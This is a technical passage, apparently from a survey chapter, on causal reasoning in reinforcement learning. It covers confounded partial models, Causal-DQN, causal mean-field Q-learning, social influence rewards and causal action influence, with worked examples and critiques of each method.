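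In their example, an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It sees which bear it has met, then hugs the bear or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. The agent could instead stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Staying at home is the best choice, because even an agent that hugs only teddy bears averages 0.5 in the forest.

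Suppose the agent intends to hug teddy bears and run from grizzlies, but explores by picking an action at random a tenth of the time. It then hugs 95% of the teddy bears and 5% of the grizzlies. A partial model learns to predict the reward from the sequence of actions alone, without the bear. In the agent's data, 95% of hugs involved a teddy bear, so the model predicts

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925

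for going to the forest and hugging. The true average reward for hugging whatever bear appears is 0.25. An agent that plans with this model goes to the forest when it should stay at home.

The problem gets worse as the agent learns from experience when to hug, because the prediction approaches 1 while the agent's real average in the forest never exceeds 0.5. Rezende and colleagues likewise found, across 500 randomly generated policies, that the model's predictions became more unrealistically optimistic as the policy that generated its data improved.

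This does not contradict Schulte and Poupart's proof, which requires the model to condition on every direct cause of the action. The bear is a direct cause of the hug, but only the policy had it as an input, so the model is in the same position as the coach who cannot see injuries. Learning online is therefore not enough by itself, and one also has to check the inputs of the model that the agent uses for planning.

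One remedy is to collect data with actions that do not depend on the bear. The model then learns the correct 0.25, but in a complex environment, an agent that acts blindly needs an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations. The 0.25 also understates the forest's value to a sensible agent, which would look at the bear before deciding.

Rezende and colleagues instead give the model a variable z through which all of the policy's information reaches the action. The agent's designer controls the policy's computations and can choose this variable. One option is the intended action, before exploration sometimes replaces it with a random one. Once z is known, the bear has no further influence on which action the agent takes. The model learns how often each z occurs and what reward follows each combination of z and action:

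| Intended action | Action taken | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hug | Hug | 1 |
| Hug | Run | 0 |
| Run | Hug | −0.5 |
| Run | Run | 0 |

For a new policy ψ that chooses action a with probability ψ(a | z), the predicted reward is

Σ P(z) ψ(a | z) r(z, a)

where the sum runs over all intentions and actions, and r(z, a) is the average reward in the table. Each intention occurs half the time. Always hugging gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, and following the intention gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Both predictions are correct, and both are below the 0.6 for staying at home. The third row of the table exists only because the agent explores. Without exploration, it would never hug after intending to run, and the model would have to guess the result.

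Using the agent's whole internal state as z provides the most information, but that state is hard to predict and may contain a lot of irrelevant detail. The intended action has few possible values, so planning with it takes little computation. If the original policy acted at random, though, its intended actions carry no information about the bear, and the planner can do no better than choose the same action for both bears.

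The repair also worked with models that learned from data. A planner with the ordinary partial model kept choosing the forest, while one with the corrected model stayed at home. In a small version of Pac-Man, planning with the ordinary model earned visibly less reward. Rezende and colleagues also tested a three-dimensional maze in which food appeared at random on the left or the right. The corrected model generated food in about half of its simulated walks to one side, which is the correct share, but the ordinary model generated it too often. MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, also plans with a partial model, though several features of its search reduce the harm.

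### Learning from logs with a worst-case bound

If an agent can learn only from logged data, and the log omits something the behaviour policy used to choose actions, the effects of those actions are generally not identifiable. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) have the agent learn a lower bound on the value of each action and choose the action with the highest bound.

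The bound works like the lower end of the range of possible effects at the fork in the road: wherever the demonstrator did something other than x, the method assumes that x would have had the worst possible result. Let r(s, x) be the average recorded reward, r_min the lowest possible reward, and V(s) the highest bound among the actions in state s. The lower bound L satisfies

L(s, x) = P(x | s) [r(s, x) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, x) V(s′)] + (1 − P(x | s)) [r_min + γ min V]

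where the sum runs over the next states s′, and min V is the lowest value of V in any state. Li and colleagues prove that L never exceeds the true value of the action under the best policy. An agent that follows the actions with the highest bounds will earn at least as much as the bound promises.

The guaranteed reward can be modest. In the store, the manager orders on 90% of empty mornings and 10% of full ones, and the lowest reward is zero. The formula gives 0.9 for the manager's more common choice at each stock level and 0.82 for the rarer one, so the agent orders only when the store is empty. This earns 1.8, which is more than the guaranteed 0.9 and the manager's 1, but it is the worst possible rule based on stock alone. The bound uses the worst case more often for actions the demonstrator rarely took, so it tends to favour the demonstrator's habits, and the agent's performance depends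 a good deal on whether those habits were good.

Li and colleagues turn the formula into a version of the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q-function from the pixels of a video game. Ordinary DQN uses each recorded step to update only the action taken. Causal-DQN, their version, updates every action at each step:

- For the action that the demonstrator took, the target is the usual one: the reward plus γ times the value of the next state.
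- For every other action, the target is r_min plus γ times the value of the worst state, which the program estimates by sampling states and taking the lowest value.

The tests used twelve Atari games. A skilled demonstrator saw the whole screen, but the learners saw it with parts masked. In Pong, the mask covered the opponent and the score. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so in the masked records, shots to the centre look better than they are.

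Three ordinary DQN agents served as baselines. Two learned from the demonstrator's masked records, one of them with a memory, and the third played the masked game itself. After a million steps, the average scores over five training runs were:

| Game | Demonstrator | Best baseline | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 232 | 59 | 283 |
| Asterix | 3,081 | 650 | 2,587 |
| Boxing | 89 | −1 | 72 |
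| Breakout | 219 | 5 | 131 |
| Chopper Command | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 35,400 | 13,674 | 44,196 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,317 | 1,192 | 1,748 |
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.4 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | 4,421 | 323 | 4,459 |
| Road Runner | 16,561 | 1,168 | 27,414 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 282 | 980 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 and the baselines averaged between 0.09 and 0.13. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games despite seeing less. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may have relied on irrelevant parts of the screen. In Gopher, for example, the demonstrator follows the gopher as it tunnels underground. Causal-DQN, which cannot see the tunnel, learned to wait near the centre and move only when the gopher digs out, which worked better.

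Removing the bias from confounding may not explain the whole improvement. The agent that learned by playing the masked game also scored poorly, even though its data were free of this bias because it saw everything that influenced its own actions. Li and colleagues report that this agent usually starts to improve after about three million steps. Part of the advantage of Causal-DQN is therefore speed, and a good demonstrator probably contributes to that. A baseline that simply imitated the demonstrator would have helped to separate these explanations, but none of the three baselines did so.

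The proof also does not cover the games, because it assumes that the hidden variables are drawn afresh at every step. In Pong, for example, the opponent's position depends on where it was a moment earlier. The scores are good evidence that the method can work in practice, but they do not test the guarantee.

### Exploration randomises only the agent's own action

So far, this section has covered the effects of the agent's actions. Schulte and Poupart point out that the do-operator applies to any variable in a causal model, so one could also ask what would happen if a player were moved away from the goal or injured. But their results for reinforcement learning cover only interventions on the action. Rezende and colleagues note a similar limit to their repair, which keeps a model correct when the policy changes but not under other interventions in the environment.

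Suppose a delivery robot trains a neural network to predict falls from its speed and whether it sees a wet-floor sign. The robot varies its speed at random, so its data reveal the effect of speed. Cleaners put up the sign when the floor is wet, and the robot cannot detect the water itself, so it is right to slow down when it sees the sign. But if an analyst changes the sign input from 1 to 0, the network predicts fewer falls, although taking down a real sign would not dry the floor. If removing signs were one of the robot's actions, it would learn through exploration that doing so does not prevent falls.

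The same problem arises with other agents. Suppose a neighbouring shop decides each day whether to hold a sale, using a crowd forecast that the store's agent does not see. Crowds come on half of all days, and the neighbour holds a sale on 90% of crowded days and 10% of quiet ones. The store makes a profit with these probabilities:

| | No sale next door | Sale next door |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded day | 0.8 | 0.6 |
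| Quiet day | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A sale next door always lowers the store's chance of a profit by 0.2. In the agent's data, however, the store makes a profit on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 56% of days with a sale and 44% of days without one. A network that predicts profit from the agent's order and the neighbour's sale will therefore learn that sales next door help. The agent can't correct this error by randomising its own orders, however much data it collects, because its orders don't affect when the neighbour holds a sale.

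Briglia, in *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes policies as vulnerable to confounding, especially when there are several agents, unless they are learned online and on-policy with full observability. A mean-field method for large groups of agents appeals to learning by interaction, but because of this vulnerability, interaction alone does not show that a network has learned the effects of the other agents' actions.

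A researcher who runs all the agents in a simulator can estimate these effects either by randomising the other agent's action as well, or by recording every input to that agent's policy and conditioning on those inputs. The second method works because Schulte and Poupart's proof applies to any variable whose direct causes are all in the data. If the records include the forecast and the forecast is accurate, comparing days with the same forecast gives the correct effect of −0.2. This would not work if the neighbour always followed the forecast, because the records would then contain no sales on quiet days and no crowded days without a sale.

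## Estimating how other agents' actions affect an agent's policy

An agent's exploration randomises its own actions but not those of the agents around it. When hundreds of agents share an environment, it is hard to give a network all of their actions, so mean-field learning gives it only the average of the neighbours' actions. Causal mean-field Q-learning replaces that average with one neighbour's action, measures how much the agent's policy changes, and gives neighbours with a larger effect more weight in the average. The result correctly describes the agent's network but is weak evidence of an effect in the environment. Other methods estimate how an agent's own action affects what the others do, which requires fewer assumptions.

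### Replacing the neighbours with their average

The value of an agent's action depends on what the other agents do. With 64 agents and five actions each, there are more than 10⁴⁴ joint actions. In independent Q-learning, each agent learns values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of its environment, which changes as they learn.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an agent's Q-function is an average of separate terms, one for each of its N neighbours:

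Q(s, a, a₁, …, a_N) = (1/N) Σ Q(s, a, a_k)

Here s is the state, a is the agent's own action and a_k is the action of neighbour k. Each a_k is a list with a 1 for the chosen action and zeros elsewhere. With two possible actions, action 1 is (1, 0). The average of these lists, ā, gives the share of neighbours that took each action. If two of three neighbours took action 1, ā is (2/3, 1/3).

The method then evaluates every term at ā instead of a_k. The differences a_k − ā sum to zero, so the first-order errors cancel. The second-order errors are bounded if Q is smooth, and Yang and colleagues argue that they tend to cancel when the neighbours are alike. This leaves

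Q(s, a, a₁, …, a_N) ≈ Q(s, a, ā)

A network for this function has the same number of inputs for five neighbours as for five hundred. The agent chooses its action with probability

π(a | s, ā) = exp(βQ(s, a, ā)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b, ā))

where the sum runs over its possible actions b. A larger β makes the agent favour the highest-valued action more strongly. The average comes from the neighbours' previous actions, because all agents choose their next ones at the same time.

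In one test by Yang and colleagues, each agent picked a number from 0 to 9, and the group's reward depended on the total. With 500 or 1,000 agents, the mean-field methods learned to coordinate, while four other methods did not learn at all. Yang and colleagues also prove that the method converges to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own policy. The proof requires a strong assumption about every game the agents meet during training, though the method often converged without it.

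*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) still uses the average, applying it to offline learning with thousands of agents. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reduces the computation further by learning from a subsample of the agents, and proves that the resulting policy converges to the optimal one.

### Setting the average to one neighbour's action

An average gives every neighbour the same weight, and with only a few neighbours it can change sharply from one step to the next. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose causal mean-field Q-learning (CMFQ) as a remedy. They write the decision as a structural causal model (SCM) in which the state and the average determine the policy. For each neighbour k, they replace the average with that neighbour's action and compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the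 two policies:

D_k = D(π(· | s, ā) ‖ π(· | s, do(ā = a_k)))

The program has full access to both policies, so it can compare them directly. Ma and colleagues interpret a large divergence as a sign that the agent's preferred action could be a bad response to that neighbour.

The divergences become weights in a new average, ǎ:

w_k = (D_k + ε) / Σ (D_j + ε)

ǎ = Σ w_k a_k

The sums run over the agent's neighbours. The smoothing constant ε keeps the weights from varying too much during training. As ε grows, every weight approaches 1/N and the method approaches ordinary mean-field Q-learning. When all the neighbours take the same action, every divergence is zero, and a positive ε keeps the weights defined.

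Suppose an agent has three neighbours, whose last actions were 1, 1 and 2. At the plain average (2/3, 1/3), the agent's policy is (0.7, 0.3). Setting the input to action 1 changes the policy to (0.8, 0.2), and setting it to action 2 changes it to (0.5, 0.5). The divergences are

0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.028 for action 1

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082 for action 2

With ε = 0.01, the three numerators are 0.038, 0.038 and 0.092, so the weights are 0.23, 0.23 and 0.55. The new average is about (0.45, 0.55), so action 2 has more than half the weight although only one neighbour took it. If the policy varies linearly with the share of action 2, as these values do, the agent's probability of its own first action falls from 0.70 to 0.64.

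During training, the program repeats these steps:

1. Each agent computes its policy at the plain average of its neighbours' previous actions.
2. It sets the average to each neighbour's action in turn and computes the divergences and weights.
3. It forms ǎ and draws its action from π(· | s, ǎ).
4. All agents act, and the program stores the state, actions, rewards, next state and weighted averages.
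5. The program samples stored steps and adjusts each Q-network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a, ǎ) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, b, ǎ).

The target takes the maximum over the agent's next actions b. An older copy of the network computes the target, and the program refreshes this copy at regular intervals.

### What the weights respond to

In the formula for D_k, neighbours differ only in their actions, so two neighbours who take the same action get the same weight, even if one is next to the agent and the other is at the edge of its view. Ma and colleagues plot the weights that one agent gave its teammates in a battle and find high values on the front line, which they attribute to the fighting there. The formula can produce this pattern only if agents on the front line were taking different actions from the rest.

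The total weight on each action therefore depends only on the state and the unweighted average of the neighbours' actions. An ordinary mean-field network already receives both, so it could in principle learn the same policy. CMFQ may make a good policy easier to learn, but it gives the agent no new information about its neighbours.

The weights also tend to favour rare actions. Suppose there are two actions and a share p of the neighbours take action 2. The average is then at a distance proportional to p from action 1 and to 1 − p from action 2. For a policy that varies linearly with the average, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, as long as the changes are small. With ε = 0, the total weight on action 2 is then

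p(1 − p)² / [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = 1 − p

The weighting swaps the two actions' shares, so if nine neighbours out of ten take action 1, the weighted average is about what it would be if nine had taken action 2. A larger ε reduces this effect. Giving rare actions more weight may be sensible in a battle, where one attack can matter more than nine routine moves, but they would get the same extra weight if they were harmless and the policy responded linearly to them.

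Much of this comes from the choice of intervention. Setting the average to action 2 simulates all three neighbours taking action 2. Estimating the effect of a single neighbour's action would mean changing only that action and recomputing the average. If neighbour 3 had taken action 1, the average would have been (1, 0) and the divergence 0.028. If neighbour 1 had taken action 2, the average would have been (1/3, 2/3) and, with the same linear policy, the divergence would have been 0.022. With ε = 0.01, the weights are then 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38, and the minority action no longer dominates. Ma and colleagues leave alternatives to their intervention for future work.

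### Battles and pursuits

The main experiment used a battle between two armies of 64 agents on a grid. The army with more survivors won. Each agent saw part of the field and knew the others' last actions. Agents gained 5 points for a kill, lost 0.1 for attacking or dying, and lost 0.005 for moving. Only the agent that landed the final blow got the points for a kill, so agents had a reason to let others attack first.

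Ma and colleagues trained each method through self-play, then matched the methods against one another. CMFQ did best, followed by a mean-field method with attention weights, plain mean-field Q-learning and independent Q-learning. The attention method weights neighbours by scores computed from their observations, which a real-world agent may not have. A version of CMFQ with random numbers in place of the divergences did worse than using the plain average.

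They then gave the agents larger armies to control, without retraining them, against plain mean-field agents that had trained at the larger size. CMFQ agents trained with 64 per side won nearly 100% of battles against opponents trained with 100 per side, and 32% against opponents trained with 400. The attention and plain mean-field agents scaled less well.

In a predator-prey game, slow predators had to surround faster prey. Training used 20 predators and 40 prey, and tests used up to 180 predators and 360 prey. Predators trained with CMFQ earned more reward than those trained with the other two methods, and their total reward changed less as the number of agents grew. They drove prey to the edges of the map and used teammates that had already caught prey as obstacles.

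A further test in another simulator again used 20 predators and 40 prey. Against plain mean-field prey, CMFQ predators earned an average of 6.68 per step and attention predators earned 6.05. When CMFQ and attention agents played each other, the predators scored almost the same, at 3.15 for CMFQ and 3.02 for attention, but CMFQ prey averaged −4.23 and attention prey averaged −11.07. Collisions explain little of the gap between the prey. Each collision gives a predator 10 points and takes 10 from a prey, so at these predator scores, each prey lost only about 1.5 points per step to collisions in both cases. Nearly all of the difference must come from the game's other penalty for prey, for leaving the permitted area.

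Varying the weights at random did not help, which shows that the divergences contain useful information. A second ablation varied ε from 0.001 to 1. CMFQ beat the other methods across this range, and its win rate moved towards that of the plain average when ε was large. This also suggests that the divergences produce the gain.

Neither test shows that the gain depends on estimating a causal effect. If weighting neighbours by how rare their actions are, without any intervention, worked as well, the causal account would be unnecessary. The comparison with attention is also inconclusive, because the two methods differ in their inputs as well as in how they compute the weights. *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* (2025) trains its attention weights to help predict rewards, so correlation-based weights need not depend on how similar two agents' observations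 are. Win rates do not measure the accuracy of the causal estimates. A direct test would force a neighbour in the simulator to act differently and compare the result with the estimate.

### Does the causal justification hold?

Ma and colleagues argue that a neural causal model (NCM) can replace a structural causal model (SCM) under certain constraints, and that a policy learned by interaction contains interventional information. They conclude that setting one of the policy's inputs is enough to estimate the effect of an interaction.

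The claim about NCMs is correct, and Ma and colleagues cite Xia and colleagues and Zečević and colleagues for it. But the theorem of Xia and colleagues applies only if the model fits the observations and follows the true causal graph, and the effect is identifiable. Ma and colleagues do not show that these conditions hold for their Q-network, which does not have the form of an NCM because it has no noise inputs and no networks that generate the state or the neighbours' actions. It is also trained to fit expected returns instead of the distribution of observations. The graph, in which the state and the average determine the policy, correctly describes how the program computes the policy, but estimating an effect in the environment would also require knowing what causes the neighbours' actions.

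The claim about interaction holds for the agent's own actions if the network receives everything that influenced them, but it does not extend to the neighbours' actions because agents in the battle see only part of the field. A neighbour may react to something the agent cannot see, just as the shop next door held sales when it expected crowds.

Suppose teammates usually retreat when they see an enemy that is hidden from the agent. The Q-network learns that holding position after a retreat is dangerous, so setting the average to "retreat" changes the policy a great deal. But ordering the teammates to retreat would not make an enemy more likely to be there. The agent is still right to react to an ordinary retreat, because it is evidence of danger. A method can therefore improve an agent's play even if its weights are inaccurate estimates of the effects of the neighbours' actions.

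Even without these assumptions, D_k correctly measures how far the network's policy moves when the program replaces the average with a_k, because the program has the function and can run it. CMFQ needs only this measurement to compute its weights. McGrath and colleagues limit themselves to this weaker kind of claim when they treat a language model as a causal model of its own computation.

The network may still have learned little about the inputs that this calculation uses. An average equal to a single action occurs in training only when the agent has one neighbour or all its neighbours take the same action. If ten neighbours each choose independently between two equally likely actions, they all agree once in 512 steps on average. In those steps every divergence is zero, so the weights are equal whatever the network has learned. In most other steps, the method compares the policy at the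 average with the policy at an input the network has rarely seen. The stored data contain weighted averages instead of plain ones, so the policy at ā may also be an extrapolation. The divergence then correctly describes the network but may depend heavily on its initial parameters.

### Rewarding an agent's influence on others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also compare policies with a divergence, but they measure how an agent's own action changes the policies of others. Each agent receives an extra reward for this influence. For agent k, the influence reward is

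c_k = Σ D(p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j))

p(a_j | s_j) = Σ p(a_j | ã_k, s_j) p(ã_k | s_j)

The first sum is over the other agents j, and the second is over the actions ã_k that agent k could have taken. The formula compares agent j's policy after k's actual action with j's average policy over all the actions k could have taken. Training maximises a weighted sum of this reward and the environment reward.

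Suppose agent j walks to an orchard with probability 0.9 if agent k moves and 0.1 if k stays still. If k moves half the time, j's average probability is 0.5, and either action earns k

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If k moves 90% of the time, the average is 0.82. Agent k then earns a reward of 0.025 for moving and 1.24 for staying still, so its expected reward is about 0.15. If k always moves, it earns nothing. Jaques and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much one action reveals about the other. An agent therefore earns more when its actions reveal more about the other agent's.

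They tested the reward in two games with five agents, where each apple earned one point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few remain nearby, so greedy picking depletes the supply. In both games an agent can gain in the short run at the others' expense, but everyone does better if all cooperate.

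| Method | What an agent uses about the others | Cleanup score | Harvest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic | No special access | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (earlier work) | Their rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | Their policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | Their policies | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model | Their observed actions | 392 | 588 |

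The scores are the group's total reward at the end of training. Every version of the influence reward beat the standard method, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. Jaques and colleagues used the best settings found for each method and five random seeds. In Harvest they left out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the group's total is higher when fewer agents collect them.

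In one Cleanup run, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movement signaled to another agent that an apple had appeared outside that agent's view. In a simpler test, an agent could open a box to release another agent or just eat apples. It opened the box in 88% of runs with the influence reward and never without it.

The basic version, influence through actions, computes the effect by running agent j's policy network with a different action for k while keeping j's observation and memory the same. This network also chooses j's action in the game, so the effect on its output is a real effect on j's choice. The method requires k to act before j and j to see what k did. In this version, agents that receive the influence reward can influence only agents that do not receive it.

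With the learned model, an agent doesn't need access to other agents' policies. Each agent trains a network to predict everyone's next actions from their previous actions and its own view and memory. These inputs cover what the agent's own policy used to choose its action, so the prediction can show that action's effect, unlike CMFQ's estimates for the neighbours' actions. Jaques and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a causal graph. The model may still be inaccurate, because it has to predict both how the environment will change and what the other agent remembers. Jaques and colleagues therefore reward an agent only for influencing agents within its view.

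Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could change another's behaviour by getting in its way, so a large influence is not necessarily helpful. They expect this to happen less with messages, because the listener learns only from the environment's reward and can ignore a useless message. Across 100 training runs with different settings and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits their explanation, but settings that helped agents learn in general could have raised both influence and reward.

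### Influence that depends on the situation

A robot can easily block another robot directly in front of it, but hardly affects one across the room. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) therefore rewards agents for reaching states in which their actions can affect others. It measures the influence of agent i on agent j by the mutual information between i's action and j's next state, given i's current state. The mutual information is zero if j's next state has the same distribution whichever action i takes. Jaques and colleagues instead reward the particular action an agent took, and measure its effect on other agents' actions.

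Mutual information depends on how often each action occurs. An agent that almost always takes the same action appears to have little influence, even if another action would have a large effect. Du and colleagues therefore give every action the same probability. They estimate the influence with a learned transition model and a second network, and add the estimate to the team's reward.

Du and colleagues tested the method on pursuit, navigation and formation tasks with three to five trained agents. It generally achieved higher rewards than three other methods, including social influence rewards, but its advantage was small with four predators, and it only matched one of the other methods in the three-agent formation task. In an ablation with five predators, performance fell when they drew actions from stored experience instead of choosing them uniformly. They attribute the drop to the stored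 actions, which they believe could not reveal causal effects because they came from a mixture of policies.

Sampling an agent's action uniformly inside the transition model does not fully solve this problem, because the model also learns from the stored experience. Suppose two robots start training with random movements and both later learn to head for their targets. In the pooled data, one robot's purposeful movements occur together with the other's, because both come from late in training. The stage of training is then a confounder, and its effect can appear in the model as an influence of one robot on the other. Including the stage of training among the model's inputs would help, as would using only recent data.

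## Estimating how an agent's own action affects the environment

A robot arm can move a cup only when it is close enough to touch it. In most states its actions don't affect the cup, so it learns little about moving cups from much of its experience. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) measures how much an object's next state depends on the agent's action in a given state. It uses mutual information, as does the measure of one robot's influence on another. Because exploration randomises the agent's actions, the estimate can capture an effect in the environment and not only on a network's output. The estimate requires a complete record of the state and an accurate transition model.

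### Causal action influence

In the causal graph for one time step, arrows run from the action and from every object to every object's next state, because any of them might interact at some point. In a given state s, most of these arrows are inactive. Seitzer and colleagues remove the inactive arrows and call the result the local causal graph. The agent is "in control" of object j in state s if the arrow from the action to j's next state remains.

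To detect this arrow, they define the causal action influence

C_j(s) = E[D(P(s′_j | s, a) ‖ P(s′_j | s))]

where s′_j is the object's next state and the expectation runs over the actions a. P(s′_j | s) is the average of the distributions P(s′_j | s, a) over those actions. The influence is zero if the object's next state has the same distribution whatever the agent does, and positive otherwise.

Suppose an arm can push left or right, and each action has probability one half. When the arm is far from the cup, neither action moves the cup. Each action's prediction equals the average prediction, so the influence is 0. When the arm grips the cup, the cup always moves in the direction of the push. The average prediction then gives each direction probability one half, and each action's divergence from it is 1 × ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, so the influence is about 0.69. If the grip slips and the cup moves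 the wrong way one time in ten, the influence falls to 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The influence describes a state, not a single action. If the arm is next to the cup and moves away, the cup doesn't move, but the state has a high influence because another action would have moved the cup. One could instead compare each action with what would have happened without it. Seitzer and colleagues avoid this because it requires defining the normal outcome and having an action with no influence, which some agents lack. For an arm holding a cup in the air, for example, "doing nothing" could mean holding still or letting go.

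### Estimating the influence

The method estimates the influence in four steps:

1. Train a network on recorded steps to predict the mean and variance of the object's next position from the state and action.
2. For the state s, draw K actions uniformly and run the network on each.
3. Average the K predicted distributions.
4. Compute the divergence of each prediction from the average, and take the mean.

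Seitzer and colleagues used 64 actions in their detection tests and 32 when training agents. The prediction for each action is a normal distribution, but the average of these predictions generally is not, so the divergence between a prediction and the average has no exact formula. The researchers approximate it and replace negative results with zero.

As with influence between agents, drawing actions from the agent's own policy would make the estimated effect depend on which actions that policy favors. If the policy always pushed left, the estimate would be zero even while the arm gripped the cup. Stored data also come from many past policies, which the program may be unable to reconstruct.

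Seitzer and colleagues prove that the choice of distribution does not affect whether an influence exists, as long as every action has a positive probability, but it does affect the size of the influence. If only one action in a hundred moves the cup, uniform sampling gives 0.056, while choosing that action half the time gives 0.69. The largest value that any policy can achieve is called one-step empowerment, and uniform sampling gives a lower bound on it that is easier to compute. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses empowerment together with a mask that represents the causal structure.

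The uniformly sampled actions are used only as inputs to the trained network, which has to extrapolate unless its training data contain similar actions in similar states. Training only on randomly chosen actions would avoid a mismatch between the data and the sampled actions, but an agent that acts randomly rarely reaches interesting states. Seitzer and colleagues got better models by training on all the data.

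They tested the estimates directly by checking whether they were high in states where the arm could affect the object. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random state with influence above a random state without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On a simulated pick-and-place task, causal action influence scored 0.97, the simulator's contact signal scored 0.79, and a method based on a transformer's attention weights scored 0.46. The correct answers for this task came from a rule about how far the arm could reach in one step, so they contain some errors. In a simpler sliding task, where the simulation gives the correct answers, causal action influence scored 1.00 to two decimals.

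### Three uses in robot learning

Seitzer and colleagues then used the measure to speed up learning in simulated tasks where an arm receives a reward only when an object reaches its target. Their baseline already used hindsight experience replay, which lets the agent learn from failed attempts by treating the position the object reached as the goal.

The simplest way to use C_j(s) is to add a multiple of it to the task reward as an exploration bonus. With the bonus alone, the arm learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air after 2,000 episodes. With both rewards, it reached a 60% success rate on pick-and-place four times faster than the baseline. The multiple needs tuning, because too large a bonus outweighs the task reward.

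The program can also use the measure to choose exploratory actions. It samples several actions and takes the one whose predicted outcome diverges most from the average. In this experiment, 30% of actions were exploratory, and choosing them this way instead of at random roughly doubled the speed of learning.

The third use is to rank stored episodes by their total influence and train the agent more often on the highest-ranked ones. Within an episode, the program samples all steps equally, because the agent also has to learn the value of the steps that lead up to contact. On three tasks, this method reached 60% success 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than prioritised experience replay, which favours steps where the agent's value estimates were most wrong. It also matched or beat a method that used the simulator's physics to calculate how much energy the arm transferred to the object.

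Combining two or three of these uses made learning 4 to 10 times faster than using none. With all three, the agent reached 95% success on pick-and-place in 3,000 episodes.

### Recombining recorded experience

Knowing what an action does not affect is also useful. If every recorded demonstration of opening a microwave took place with a cabinet open, a policy trained on these records may fail when the cabinet is closed, even though the cabinet does not affect the microwave. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, break such correlations by creating new records from old ones.

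For each recorded state, the method computes how much the action influences each object and marks an object as unaffected if that influence is below a threshold. It then replaces an unaffected object's current and next states with those from another record in which the object was also unaffected. The action and everything it affects stay the same. For example, a record of the agent opening the microwave while the cabinet is open can become one in which the cabinet is closed.

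The method assumes that objects rarely affect one another, so it estimates only the arrows from the action. This is reasonable for a kettle and a cabinet but not for a stack of blocks. A swap can also produce an impossible record, such as one where the arm passes through a cube that was swapped into its path. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept a small fraction of such records because checking the influence again in the new state would require the model to extrapolate.

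In one experiment, they trained a policy on demonstrations from a simulated kitchen and tested it with other objects in unfamiliar positions. The rival method in this table also recombines records, but uses attention weights to decide what to swap:

| Task | Influence-based swaps | Attention-based swaps | No added records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Microwave | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
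| Sliding cabinet | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Burner | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Light switch | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hinged cabinet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The figures are success rates. Swapping objects cannot add movements the arm never made. No demonstration began with either cabinet or the light switch, so the policy had no examples of reaching them from the starting position.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues also replayed the actions from recombined records in the simulator. The resulting states mostly matched the next states their method had produced, while many of the records from competing methods violated the simulator's dynamics. This is better evidence for the causal estimates than the success rates, which also depend on the learning algorithm.

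Whether recombined records work better than records simulated with a transition model depends on the data. When four cubes were always in a line during training but scattered during testing, recombined records worked much better. In a task with two cubes, little data and no such misleading pattern, simulated records worked better.

### Removing redundant actions

An agent also wastes time on actions that do nothing, such as trying to pick up an object when none is there. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, give each action its own score:

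C(a | s) = D(P(s′ | s, a) ‖ P(s′ | s))

This is the term that causal action influence averages over actions, except that it is computed for the whole next state. Here P(s′ | s) is an average over the actions of the policy π, so the scores depend on that policy.

Computing this divergence directly is difficult when states are images. Liu and colleagues avoid it with an inverse model, which predicts the action from the states before and after it. By Bayes' rule,

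P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s) = P(a | s, s′) / π(a | s)

Their lemma follows by taking logarithms and averaging over the next states that follow a:

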